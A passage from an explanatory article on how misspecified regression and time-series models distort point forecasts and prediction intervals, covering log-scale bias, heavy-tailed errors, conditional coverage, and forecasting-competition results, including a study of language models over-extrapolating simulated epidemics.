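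A partial remedy is to fit the model to the lower half of the sample's range and forecast the upper half. In the $x^2$ example, the outcomes in the upper half exceed the line's forecasts by 0.25 on average. With 25 points in each half, though, the standard error of that gap is about 0.22, so this check is weaker than testing for a squared term. It also covers only extrapolation from 0.5 to 1, so a model can pass it and still forecast badly between 1 and 2.

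### Straight lines on a log scale

A common response to a curve is to transform the outcome so that the relationship becomes straight. If a quantity grows by a constant percentage, its logarithm follows a straight line. Analysts use this for prices, epidemics and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The model is

$$\log y = a + bx + \text{error}.$$

To return to the original units, the analyst takes the exponential of the forecast. As SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* explains, the result is a forecast of the median, not the mean. Taking exponentials preserves order, so if half the outcomes lie above the forecast on the log scale, half still do afterwards. But it changes the distances between them. If the median is 100, errors of +0.5 and −0.5 on the log scale give outcomes of about 165 and 61. The high outcome is further from 100 than the low one, which pulls the mean above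 the median.

If the errors on the log scale are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean is larger than the median by a factor of $\exp(\sigma^2/2)$. At $\sigma = 0.5$ this factor is about 1.13, so a median of 100 goes with a mean of about 113. Forecasting the median gives the smallest average absolute error, while forecasting the mean gives the smallest average squared error. A planner also needs the mean to forecast a total. If a company adds up median sales forecasts for a thousand shops with $\sigma = 0.5$, the result will be about 12% below expected total sales.

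The interval does not need this correction, because exponentiating its endpoints gives an interval that covers the same outcomes. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a median of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 38 to 266, ignoring estimation error.

The factor $\exp(\sigma^2/2)$ depends on the errors being normal, and other error distributions need different factors. Analysts can instead multiply by the average of the exponentiated residuals, which does not assume normality but can depend heavily on a few large residuals. *Bias corrections for exponentially transformed forecasts* (Demetrescu, Golosnoy and Titova, 2020) compared corrections under several error distributions and on financial volatility data, and found none that was best in every case. If the relationship is still curved on the log scale, fitting a straight line inflates the residual variance, so an analyst who uses that variance for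 $\sigma^2$ makes the correction too large.

Taking logs also makes extrapolation errors multiplicative. If the line is 0.69 too high on the natural log scale, the forecast in original units is twice as large as it should be, and if it is 2.3 too high, the forecast is ten times as large.

### Global temperature in 2050

*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) fits straight and curved trends to five records of global temperature. Each record has 672 monthly values from 1970 to 2025. The models adjust for El Niño and solar activity. One curved trend is quadratic, so its warming rate rises steadily. Another uses $t \log t$, where $t$ is time, so its warming rate rises more and more slowly. A third estimates the shape of the curve from the data.

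The straight line and the quadratic have similar $R^2$ values. After a small adjustment for the number of terms, $R^2$ ranges across the records from 0.873 to 0.890 for the line and from 0.887 to 0.906 for the quadratic. But their projections for 2050 differ substantially. The table gives the range of projections across records, with temperatures relative to the 1850–1900 average.

| Trend | Warming rate in 2025 (°C per decade) | Warming rate in 2050 (°C per decade) | Temperature in 2050 (°C) |
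|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20–0.22 | 0.20–0.22 | 1.70–1.89 |
| $t \log t$ | 0.25–0.28 | 0.27–0.31 | 1.96–2.16 |
| Quadratic | 0.28–0.32 | 0.35–0.42 | 2.18–2.38 |
| Shape estimated from data | 0.33–0.45 | 0.56–1.26 | 2.50–3.48 |

The last row leaves out one record, Berkeley Earth, for which the estimated exponent reached the upper limit of 10 that Vera-Valdés had set. Extending that curve gives 11.6 °C by 2050, which shows that a flexible model can fit the data closely and still produce absurd forecasts.

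The data do provide evidence against the straight line. Tests on the full period reject a constant warming rate in all five records, using either the quadratic or $t \log t$. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analyst could have run the same test at the end of any earlier month. Vera-Valdés repeated the test on 432 overlapping periods and corrected for the repetition. It still rejected a constant rate in three of the five records, but in none when the records were not adjusted for El Niño and solar activity. As in the $x^2$ example, the curvature is small compared with the variation around the curve.

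The data provide much less evidence about which curve is right. In the flexible model, fixing the exponent anywhere between 2 and 8 changes the sum of squared residuals by at most 2.2%. The 95% confidence bands for the $t \log t$ and quadratic trends overlap at every date up to 2050. Vera-Valdés does not present any of these extensions as forecasts, since they contain no information about future emissions. Choosing among them would require that information or a physical model of the climate.

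The study also found two ways in which rejecting a straight trend can mislead. Temperatures in neighbouring months tend to be high or low together, and with errors correlated in this way, the standard 5% test would reject a truly straight trend 12 to 14% of the time. Vera-Valdés corrected for this by raising the cutoff. Tests for a sudden break in a straight trend will, with enough data, detect a break even if the trend bends smoothly, so an analyst could mistake the wrong functional form for a structural change.

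### Language models and simulated epidemics

A forecaster who recognises a curve can still extrapolate it too far. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested this with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They simulated 50 epidemics in populations of 100,000 to a million. New infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention between steps 70 and 149 cut transmission by 30 to 70%, after which cases peaked and declined. The language models received 60 steps from the growth phase, all before the intervention, as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead.

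Each forecast consisted of five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the outcome. For a single-number forecast, the score equals the absolute error.

The more capable language models made worse forecasts. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between general capability and forecast accuracy was −0.62 (95% confidence interval −0.83 to −0.26). As a control, the researchers used series that grew in a straight line and then dropped suddenly. On these, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61 across 30 models. The correlation was also positive when the drop was permanent. A sudden drop alone therefore did not make the more capable models forecast worse.

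Merrill and colleagues attribute the difference to the more capable language models recognising exponential growth and extending it further, which raised their 90th percentiles but left their 10th percentiles about the same. Extending an exponential too far produces much larger errors than extending a line too far. A quantity that grows by 10% a step multiplies by about 490 million over 210 steps, which is impossible in a population of a million. Someone who knew that the numbers were infections could rule this out, but no one could tell from the numbers alone when growth would stop. Telling the language models what the series represented weakened the relationship between capability and error but did not remove it.

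The correlation is across language models that differ in much besides capability, and it does not show how large the errors were. A smaller experiment with four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 addresses both points. On 100 new epidemics, the median error score at 210 steps was about 190 for the 70-billion-parameter base version and 680 for the 405-billion-parameter one. For the versions trained further to follow instructions, the scores were about 230 for the smaller model and 23,000 for the larger. On series that grew in a straight line without a drop, all four had median scores between 5 and 7. This second control changes both the shape of the growth and whether it stops, so it cannot separate their effects. It does show that the large errors did not occur because the models were generally unable to continue a series of numbers.

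## When the errors have heavy tails

Errors have heavy tails when extreme errors are far more frequent than they would be under a normal distribution with the same spread. Daily changes in share prices and exchange rates are the standard example. Heavy tails do not bias the point forecast if the errors still average zero at every predictor value. But even when the line is right, prediction intervals that assume normal errors are far too narrow at the highest coverage levels. Heavy tails also make the fitted line and the estimated spread less reliable in small samples.

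### Power-law tails and the Student t distribution

The probability of a large normal error falls faster and faster as the size increases. An error of more than 2.5 standard deviations, in either direction, occurs about once in 80 draws, and one of more than 5 about once in 1.7 million. Under a power law the probability falls much more slowly. For large $x$,

$$P(|\text{error}| > x) \approx c\,x^{-\alpha},$$

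where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the tail index. Doubling $x$ divides the probability by $2^\alpha$, which is 8 when $\alpha = 3$, however large $x$ already is. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Mikosch and de Vries (2012), in *Heavy tails of OLS*, use this definition to study ordinary least squares. They note that the exponential and lognormal distributions also have fatter tails than the normal, but consider them less suitable for the very large values in financial data.

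Student's t distribution is a convenient family with power-law tails. It is symmetric and bell-shaped, with a density proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{x^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

The degrees of freedom parameter $\nu$ is also the tail index, and the t distribution approaches the normal as $\nu$ grows. Errors also follow a t distribution if each is drawn from a normal distribution whose variance is itself drawn at random from a suitable distribution. A mixture of calm and turbulent conditions can therefore produce heavy tails even if the errors are normal within each condition.

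The multiplier $t$ in the textbook prediction interval does not protect against heavy tails, even though it also comes from a $t$ distribution. It allows only for the uncertainty in $s$, and in large samples it approaches the normal value of 1.96 whatever the distribution of the errors.

### Finite variance, infinite variance and infinite mean

The tail index $\alpha$ determines which summaries of the errors are finite. The variance is an average of squared errors, and when $\alpha$ is 2 or less, rare but enormous errors make it infinite. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the average absolute error is also infinite.

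| Tail index | Example | Average error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | t with 3 degrees of freedom | Exists | Finite |
| Above 1, up to 2 | t with 1.5 degrees of freedom | Exists | Infinite |
| 1 or less | t with 1 degree of freedom (Cauchy) | Does not exist | Infinite |

If the errors have finite variance, the central limit theorem still applies to the fitted slope in large samples. If their variance is infinite but their mean is finite, the line still describes the average outcome, but there is no finite $\sigma$ for $s$ to estimate, and $s$ tends to keep growing as data accumulate. Cauchy errors have no mean, so the line can't describe an average outcome, although the median still exists. The average of a thousand Cauchy errors varies as much as a single error.

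When the errors have infinite variance, a prediction interval can be too wide to be useful even though its coverage looks excellent. Half of all standard Cauchy errors, for example, fall within 1 of zero. But in a typical sample of 100, $s$ is about 12, so the nominal 95% interval is about ±23 and covers about 97% of outcomes. In a typical sample of 10,000, $s$ is about 118, so the interval is about ±232 and covers 99.7%.

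### A normal interval around t errors

Errors with a finite variance can also cause serious trouble. Suppose a forecaster knows the line and $\sigma$ exactly and uses the normal multipliers, but the errors follow a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled so that its standard deviation is $\sigma$. The probability that an outcome falls more than $z$ standard deviations from the forecast is then

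$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arctan z + \frac{z}{1+z^2}\right).$$

The table compares the normal intervals with the ones the forecaster should have used.

| Nominal coverage | Normal half-width | Actual coverage | Half-width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67σ | 67.3% | 0.44σ |
| 90% | 1.64σ | 93.5% | 1.36σ |
| 95% | 1.96σ | 95.7% | 1.84σ |
| 99% | 2.58σ | 97.9% | 3.37σ |
| 99.9% | 3.29σ | 98.93% | 7.46σ |

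The normal intervals are too wide up to a nominal coverage of about 96.4% and too narrow above that. For the same standard deviation, t-distributed errors are more often close to zero or very far from it than normal errors, and less often in between. The 95% interval has nearly the right coverage only because 95% is close to the level at which the normal and t intervals have the same width.

The 99% interval misses 2.1% of outcomes, twice as many as it should, and the 99.9% interval misses 1.07%, about eleven times as many as it should. Errors of more than five standard deviations occur about once in 300 cases, compared with once in 1.7 million for normal errors. If $\sigma$ is 2, the forecaster gives a 99.9% interval of ±6.6, but it would have to be ±14.9 to cover 99.9% of outcomes.

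A routine check would probably find nothing wrong. Over 1,000 independent forecasts, a correct 95% interval should miss about 50 outcomes, give or take 7, and this one would miss about 43. The forecaster might conclude that the model is slightly cautious and trust it for a 99.9% interval too. The count also doesn't measure how large the misses are. Outcomes outside the 95% interval lie on average 3.1 standard deviations from the forecast, compared with 2.3 for normal errors.

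*Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data* (Hendricks, 1996) reports a similar pattern in currency markets. Value-at-risk is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. Hendricks applied twelve ways of estimating it to 1,000 randomly chosen currency portfolios between 1983 and 1994. Eight of them multiplied an estimated standard deviation by a multiplier from the normal distribution. At the 95% level, nearly all twelve achieved the stated coverage or came very close. At the 99% level, eleven of the twelve covered only 98.2% to 98.8% of daily outcomes on average. Because value-at-risk limits only losses, the comparable figures in the t example are the one-sided ones, 96.7% at the 95% level and 98.6% at the 99% level.

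Most of the methods needed limits 10 to 15% larger to reach 99% coverage. A t distribution with four to six degrees of freedom would give about the right limit, but Hendricks found that it would substantially overstate the risk at the 95% level. Heavy tails explain only part of the shortfall, because three of the methods that fell short used percentiles of past outcomes and did not assume normality. They looked back over 125 to 500 days, in which only about one to five losses should exceed the 99th percentile, too few to locate it accurately.

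### Larger samples and skewed errors

El Khamlichi's result on large samples also applies to the t example. As the sample grows, coverage approaches 95.7% for the standard 95% interval and 98.93% for the 99.9% interval, so even in very large samples the 99.9% interval misses about eleven times as often as it should.

Lam and Veall (2002), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for single period regression forecasts*, simulated several non-normal error distributions, some symmetric and some not, and found that the standard formula failed more badly as the sample grew. One likely reason is that estimation error, the part of the forecast error closest to normal, shrinks. At the average predictor value, it makes up about 9% of the forecast error's variance with 10 observations, but only 0.1% with 1,000. The textbook multiplier also falls, from 2.31 with 10 observations to 1.96 with 1,000, so the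 intervals lose some extra width that may have partly compensated for assuming the wrong error distribution.

Some of the distributions that Lam and Veall tried were skewed, with one tail longer than the other. Skewness can leave the total coverage almost correct while putting every miss on the same side. Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution, shifted to average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. No error is below −1, but there is no upper limit. The normal 95% interval extends 1.96 on either side of the forecast. It misses 5.2% of outcomes, close to the stated 5%, but all the missed outcomes are above the interval.

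A hospital that provides enough beds for the upper limit would expect demand to exceed it 2.5% of the time, but demand would exceed it about twice that often. No outcome ever falls in the part of the interval from −1.96 to −1. An interval with 2.5% of outcomes on each side would run from 0.97 below the forecast to 2.69 above it. Given enough forecasts, counting the misses above and below separately would reveal the problem.

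### Estimates that swing between samples

The t example assumed that the forecaster knew $\sigma$. Estimating $\sigma$ is harder when the tails are heavy, because rare errors account for much of the variance. With 3 degrees of freedom, errors of more than five standard deviations occur about once in 300 draws but contribute a quarter of the variance. About 85% of samples of 50 contain no such error. In those samples $s^2$ averages only about three-quarters of $\sigma^2$, so the intervals are usually narrower than those in the table.

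A sample that does contain a huge error has the opposite problem. In the earlier example with 50 observations and $s = 2$, changing one ordinary error to 20 would raise $s$ to about 3.5 and widen the 95% prediction interval from about ±4.1 to ±7.1. More data reduces these swings slowly, because the typical error in $s^2$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ rather than $n^{-1/2}$. Halving it therefore takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four.

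The fitted line can also vary widely from sample to sample. Mikosch and de Vries simulated 20,000 samples of each size from a line with a true slope of 1, first with normal errors and then with t-distributed errors that had 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation.

| Estimated slopes | Normal, n = 25 | t errors, n = 25 | Normal, n = 100 | t errors, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
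| Middle 95% | 0.36 to 1.63 | 0.37 to 1.62 | 0.70 to 1.30 | 0.71 to 1.30 |
| Lowest | −0.41 | −2.94 | 0.32 | −0.77 |
| Highest | 2.40 | 5.54 | 1.62 | 3.41 |

The standard deviation and the middle 95% of the slope estimates are almost the same for both kinds of error, so 95% confidence intervals for the slope should be about right. But the worst samples differ. With 25 observations and t errors, one sample gave a slope of 5.54, and another gave a steep slope in the wrong direction.

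Mikosch and de Vries show that the estimated slope inherits the tail index of the errors. If the errors are independent and symmetric, and $X_i$ is each predictor value measured from its average, then for large $x$

$$P(\text{slope too high by more than } x) \approx n\,E\!\left[\left(\frac{|X_1|}{\sum X_i^2}\right)^{\alpha}\right] P(\text{error} > x).$$

The formula has this shape because a very large slope error almost always comes from one enormous error, not from many moderate ones in the same direction. The factor in front of the last probability does not depend on $x$, so doubling $x$ still divides the probability by $2^\alpha$. Extrapolating in this way from the 97.5th percentile of the simulated slopes gives a probability of about 6 in 100,000 for a slope of 5.54 or more, and a slope that large occurred once in 20,000 samples. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation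 puts the probability below $10^{-40}$.

The factor is roughly proportional to $n^{1-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the sample size. Quadrupling the sample divides the probability of a given very large slope error by 16 when $\alpha = 3$, but only by 2 when $\alpha = 1.5$, where the variance is infinite. More data does not reduce the probability when $\alpha = 1$, and increases it when $\alpha < 1$. Robust regression, which limits the influence of outliers, can make the fitted line more stable, but the next outcome will still have a heavy-tailed error.

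Mikosch and de Vries also looked for this effect in interest rates. For each of 59 months, they ran a regression across countries to see how well the gap between two-month and one-month interest rates predicted the next change in the one-month rate. The 59 slopes averaged 1.18 but ranged from −5.43 to 9.22. If the slopes were normally distributed, the probability of one as far above the average as the highest would be about 4 in 100,000. A power law with a tail index of 1.8 predicts a largest slope close to the one observed.

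This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The tail index came from the 26 largest deviations among the same slopes, so the power law should fit those deviations fairly well. The true relationship may also have changed from month to month, which would spread out the slopes even if the errors were normal.

### What a normality test can detect

An obvious precaution is to test the residuals for normality. A common test compares their skewness and kurtosis with those of a normal distribution. Kurtosis depends heavily on extreme values, so such tests will often detect t errors with 3 degrees of freedom. Nearly half of all samples of 100 such errors contain at least one that is more than four standard deviations from zero, compared with fewer than 1% of samples from a normal distribution.

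The tests have much less power when the fault affects only rare events. Suppose that 999 errors in 1,000 come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the other comes from one with a standard deviation of 10. Errors larger than 5 in either direction then occur about once in 1,600 draws, roughly a thousand times as often as they would without the unusual errors. But 90% of samples of 100 contain only ordinary errors, and a 5% test rejects normality in only 5% of those. Even if it rejected normality in all of the remaining 10%, it would detect the problem only 14% of the time.

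Estimating the probability of a rare event by counting occurrences is no easier. A sample of 100 observations has a 90% chance of containing no instance of a 1-in-1,000 event. If the event's probability were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing none would still be 37%. Seeing none in 100 observations rules out only probabilities above about 3% at the 95% confidence level. It takes about 3,000 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 event at least once.

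Forecast errors are also often correlated, especially when the forecast periods overlap. Vavra (2018), in *Assessing Distributional Properties of Forecast Errors*, cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's forecasts that tested for normality with cutoffs derived for independent data. If the errors are correlated, such a test can reject normality at the wrong rate.

A rejection also does not identify which distribution to use instead. A standard estimator of the tail index $\alpha$ uses only the $k$ largest errors and has a standard error of about $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$. If the ten largest of 100 errors give an estimate of 3, the standard error is about 0.95, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.9. The forecaster then cannot tell from the data whether the variance is finite. Even the difference between 3 and 5 degrees of freedom matters, since the correct 99.9% half-width is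 7.5$\sigma$ with 3 degrees of freedom and 5.3$\sigma$ with 5.

Forecasters disagree about whether to use normal multipliers. The lecture notes *Time Series and Forecasting Lecture 3 Forecast Intervals, Multi-Step Forecasting* present them as a useful simplification, especially in small samples. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions* calls the normality assumption "typically unjustifiable". With 100 residuals, a forecaster can avoid the assumption for a 90% interval by using percentiles of the residuals. That is too few residuals for a 99.9% interval, so the forecaster has to assume something about the shape of the tail.

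### Modelling the tail of economic growth

Growth-at-risk is a forecast of how badly an economy might do, usually expressed as a low percentile of future growth. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, make the tail index part of the forecast. An established method fits a straight line to each of several percentiles of growth, such as the 5th and the 25th, and then finds a skewed t distribution that matches them. Adrian and colleagues prove that if the extreme percentiles follow straight lines, the tail index must be the same under all economic conditions. The established method assumes straight lines but estimates a different index for different conditions, so its assumptions contradict each other.

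Adrian and colleagues instead let the tail index depend on the predictors through the formula

$$\nu(x) = \exp(x'\beta),$$

where $x'\beta$ is a weighted sum of the predictors and the exponential keeps the index positive. They estimate the weights from growth rates beyond a threshold, such as the lowest 10%, and use a power law to extrapolate further into the tail. If growth has a 10% chance of falling below the threshold, the 1st percentile is $10^{1/\nu}$ times as far from the median as the threshold is. That is 2.2 times as far when $\nu = 3$ and 1.5 times when $\nu = 6$. Financial stress can therefore make an extreme slump more likely relative to a moderate one.

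They tested both methods on US data from 1893 to 2016. They forecast growth a year ahead for 488 quarters from current growth and an index of financial stress, using only earlier data. About 49 outcomes should fall outside an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With the established method, 27 did. With the new method, 48 did, 22 on one side and 26 on the other.

The new method's result is encouraging, but the forecast periods overlap, so 488 quarters provide much less evidence than 488 independent forecasts would. The test also checks only the 5th and 95th percentiles. In the t example, a normal interval between those percentiles was somewhat too wide, while the 99.9% interval was far too narrow. Good coverage at the 5th percentile is therefore weak evidence that the method gets the risk of a 1-in-1,000 slump right.

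The two methods differ most in a crisis. When growth is at its median and financial stress is at its late-2008 level, the established method puts the 5th percentile of the next year's growth at −10.2%, and the new one puts it at −4.6%. Adrian and colleagues consider −10.2% implausibly low because the worst growth in 491 quarters of data was −7.2%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 5% probability applies only to years that follow a crisis that severe, and the data contain few of them.

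Adrian and colleagues also tested their model with the wrong formula for the tail index. They simulated data using a formula that included squared predictors, then fitted their model without them. Their model still outperformed the established method overall, but that method was misspecified too, so the comparison does not show that the new forecasts were accurate. Also, the squared terms could only raise the tail index, which makes extreme outcomes rarer. At average predictor values in the year-ahead simulations, the index rose from about 4.7 to about 10. Adrian and colleagues report similar results for other kinds of misspecification but give no details.

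Their theory also assumes that the process generating growth is stable over time. They acknowledge that the US data appear to contain structural breaks, and growth was much more volatile before 1945 than afterwards.

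## What a wrong model does to a prediction interval

A prediction interval can have the wrong centre, the wrong width, or both. Suppose the errors at some predictor value are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the interval extends $w$ either side of a centre that is too low by $b$. The probability that it contains the outcome is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w-b}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-w-b}{\sigma}\right),$$

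where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $w = 1.96\sigma$ and $b = 0$ this is 95%.

A 95% prediction interval with the right width but a centre off by one $\sigma$ contains 83% of outcomes, and nearly all the misses fall on one side. If the centre is right but the interval is 20% too narrow, it contains 88%, with equal misses above and below. Extra width can compensate for a wrong centre, but an interval whose centre is off by $\sigma$ has to be 35% wider than a well-centred one to contain 95% of outcomes.

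### Average and conditional coverage

Average coverage is how often the intervals contain the outcome over all cases, while conditional coverage is how often they do so at one predictor value. Average coverage is the mean of the conditional coverages, weighted by how often each predictor value occurs, so too much coverage at some values can offset too little at others.

The $x^2$ example shows how far apart the two can be. Let $x$ again be uniform between 0 and 1, but reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 0.3 to 0.05. With plenty of data the fitted line is $x - 1/6$, as before. The residual variance is the average squared nonlinearity plus the noise variance:

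$$s^2 = \tfrac{1}{180} + 0.05^2 \approx 0.0081, \qquad s \approx 0.090.$$

The 95% interval is therefore the line ± 0.176. At $x = 1$ the line predicts 0.833, so the upper limit is 1.009. The true average is 1, which is 0.009, or 0.18 noise standard deviations, below that limit. The lower limit is too far away to matter, so the interval contains a fraction $\Phi(0.18)$, or 57%, of outcomes. At $x = 0.5$ the line is too high by 0.083. The lower limit is then 1.85 noise standard deviations below the true average, and the interval contains 97% of outcomes.

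| $x$ | True average minus line | Conditional coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | +0.167 | 57% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | +0.077 | 98% |
| 0.21 or 0.79 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | −0.083 | 97% |
| 1.1 | +0.277 | 2% |
| 2 | +2.167 | practically 0% |

The line's interval has an average coverage of 95.8% for $x$ between 0 and 1. The curve inflates $s$ from 0.05 to 0.090, and over most of the range the extra width more than compensates for the misplaced centre. With a correct model, an interval of ± 0.098 would contain 95% of outcomes at every $x$. The line's interval is 1.8 times as wide and still misses 43% of outcomes at the ends of the range.

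A forecaster who checked the intervals by counting misses would find about 4 in 100 and have no reason to doubt the line, so good average coverage is not evidence that a model is right. If there were no noise, the line's 95% interval would contain every outcome in the middle 96% of the range and none in the rest, yet average coverage would still be about 96%.

Counting misses within groups reveals uneven coverage only if the groups separate regions where coverage differs. The lower and upper halves of the range each have 95.8% coverage because the example is symmetric. When the range is split into tenths, coverage is 84% in the first and last tenths and about 99% in the rest. The 84% is itself an average of values between 57% and 98%. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) notes that, in general, coverage over groups of predictor values does not determine coverage at a single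 value.

With noise this small, the residuals are a better check than the misses. A residual plot of 50 points would show an obvious U, and a test for a squared term would almost always reject the line. With the original noise of 0.3, the curve is much harder to detect, but it also does less harm inside the range, where coverage at the ends is 92%.

### More data does not restore conditional coverage

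Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, prove that coverage at a given predictor value can fail to converge to the nominal level as the sample grows. They consider intervals centred on the fitted value, with the same half-width at every predictor value. The half-width is based on the sizes of the model's errors on data not used to fit it, so average coverage is at least nominal if the observations are exchangeable.

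Suppose that the fitted function settles down to some limit $m(x)$ as the sample grows. It need not be the true average $\mu(x)$. Under mild conditions on the noise, coverage at $x$ then converges to

$$c(x) = P\big(|\mu(x) + \varepsilon - m(x)| \le q \;\big|\; X = x\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise and, for a 95% interval, $q$ is the 95th percentile of the absolute forecast error over all predictor values. The limit equals 95% at a given $x$ only if $q$ is also the 95th percentile of the absolute errors there.

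In the $x^2$ example with noise of 0.05, $q$ is about 0.170, slightly less than the textbook half-width. This gives average coverage of 95%, but the interval contains 53% of outcomes at the ends and 96% in the middle. A larger sample would make the estimate of $q$ more precise but would not change these figures.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four straight-line fits. In three of them, the true relationship is a straight line but the spread of the noise varies with the predictor, so the interval is centred correctly but has the wrong width. In the fourth, the spread of the noise is constant but the true relationship is a sine curve, so the interval is centred in the wrong place. Limiting coverage differs substantially from the nominal level in all four.

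A prediction interval can have the wrong width even when the line is correct. If half of all outcomes scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1 and half with a standard deviation of 3, $s$ approaches 2.24 and the textbook 95% interval is ± 4.4. This interval contains nearly all of the first group and 86% of the second, for an average of 93%.

*Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) shows that if a model that estimates the two ends of the interval directly is misspecified, the interval's coverage generally misses the nominal level, even on average. Adjusting the interval using held-out errors corrects the average coverage.

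Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee conditional coverage from a finite sample, so Zhou and colleagues try to find where it fails. They record whether each interval contained the outcome on fresh data, then train a classifier to predict this from the predictors. In simulations with 2,000 observations, they used the classifier to rank nine interval methods by conditional coverage. The rank correlation with the true order was about 0.70 to 0.80 in four settings. They caution that estimating conditional coverage can be as hard as estimating the whole distribution of outcomes. The classifier also could not reveal the failure at $x = 2$ from data between 0 and 1, and neither could any other check on that sample.

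### Why intervals are often too narrow

Forecasters commonly say that model-based intervals are too narrow. Chatfield agrees that this is true on average and gives several reasons.

One reason prediction intervals are too narrow is that analysts use the same data to choose a model and to fit it, which tends to make the residuals smaller than the future errors. Chatfield cites neural networks fitted to airline data. The standard deviation of their one-step-ahead errors was typically about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting, and the ratio was larger for more complicated networks. If normal errors have twice the assumed standard deviation, a 95% interval contains only 67% of outcomes.

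Choosing a model from the data lowers coverage, even when the right model is among the candidates. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) describes a simulation with ARIMA models, which predict a series, or its changes, from recent values and recent errors. The author generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from one such model, fitted models to the first 90 observations and forecast the last 10. When the software was given the number of terms in the true model, its 80% and 95% intervals contained only slightly fewer outcomes than they should. When it had to choose the number of terms and whether to model changes, coverage was noticeably lower. Real series would usually be harder to forecast, because they may not come from an ARIMA model and the process that generates them can change.

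Another reason is parameter uncertainty, which the textbook regression interval allows for but many time-series formulas do not. Allowing for it widened the interval by only about 1% in the earlier regression with 50 observations, so it cannot by itself explain a large shortfall there. It matters more for models with many parameters and for distant forecasts.

The environment can also change. Chatfield's examples are the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war, which suddenly altered many economic variables. Chatfield doubts that any way of calculating intervals will work well when the underlying structure shifts like this.

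A regression forecast may have a further source of error, because the forecaster often has to predict the predictor too. Suppose the slope is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and the predictor's forecast errors are independent of the noise and also have a standard deviation of 2. The combined standard deviation is 2.83, so an interval of ± 3.92, which accounts only for the noise, contains 83% of outcomes instead of 95%.

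Uncertainty about the model can be larger than all the uncertainty that the interval formula includes. Chatfield describes a study by the statistician David Draper of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models often gave very different intervals, and none of the intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future given the chosen model. If that is right, an interval that counts only this part is less than half as wide as it should be.

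### When intervals are too wide

An interval can have the right coverage and still be wider than a better model's. In the fertiliser example, leaving out soil quality made the interval about 3.2 times as wide, but it still contained 95% of outcomes. The same can happen with time series. A model that leaves out a regular seasonal pattern treats it as noise, so its intervals are wider than a seasonal model's.

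An interval can also contain more outcomes than it should. For example, the normal 50% interval covers 67% of outcomes when the errors follow a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A wrong assumption about how a series moves over time can have a similar effect. Suppose a series tends to return to its average, with 80% of its distance from the average remaining after each step, but the forecaster treats it as a random walk, in which every change is permanent. One step ahead, the interval has the right width for the forecaster's errors. Ten steps ahead, it is 1.5 times as wide as it should be, and the 95% interval contains 99.7% of outcomes.

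Attempts to correct narrow intervals can overshoot. Free Range Stats' *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* discusses software that combines several models and uses a range wide enough to include all their intervals, so one bad model can make the combined interval far too wide.

### Coverage in forecasting competitions

The M competitions, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, provide the largest body of evidence on actual coverage. The organisers hold back the last observations of many series, mostly economic and business data, and compare forecasts with them. *Confidence Intervals* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987) examined the 1,001 series of the first competition. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the stated share on the data used for fitting, but much higher on the held-back data for the great majority of series,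 horizons and methods.

Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, reports results for the same 1,001 series, forecast by exponential smoothing, which takes a weighted average of past observations and gives recent ones the most weight. Gardner measured the spread of the fitted errors separately at each horizon and multiplied it by values from the normal distribution to get the intervals. The 95% intervals contained 78.2% of outcomes.

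Later tests on held-back data gave similar results for standard models. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports coverage between 71% and 87% for 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos tested automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA models in *Forecasting in social settings* (2020), using the series from the first and third competitions. Coverage fell as low as 76.8% and never exceeded 95%. On the same data, FFORMA, a weighted combination of several methods, averaged 94.5% coverage. Its developers considered coverage and interval width when choosing the weights.

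M4, the fourth M competition, was the first to evaluate prediction intervals. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on 100,000 time series. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory*, the two methods with the most accurate point forecasts were also the first the organisers knew of to produce correct 95% intervals.

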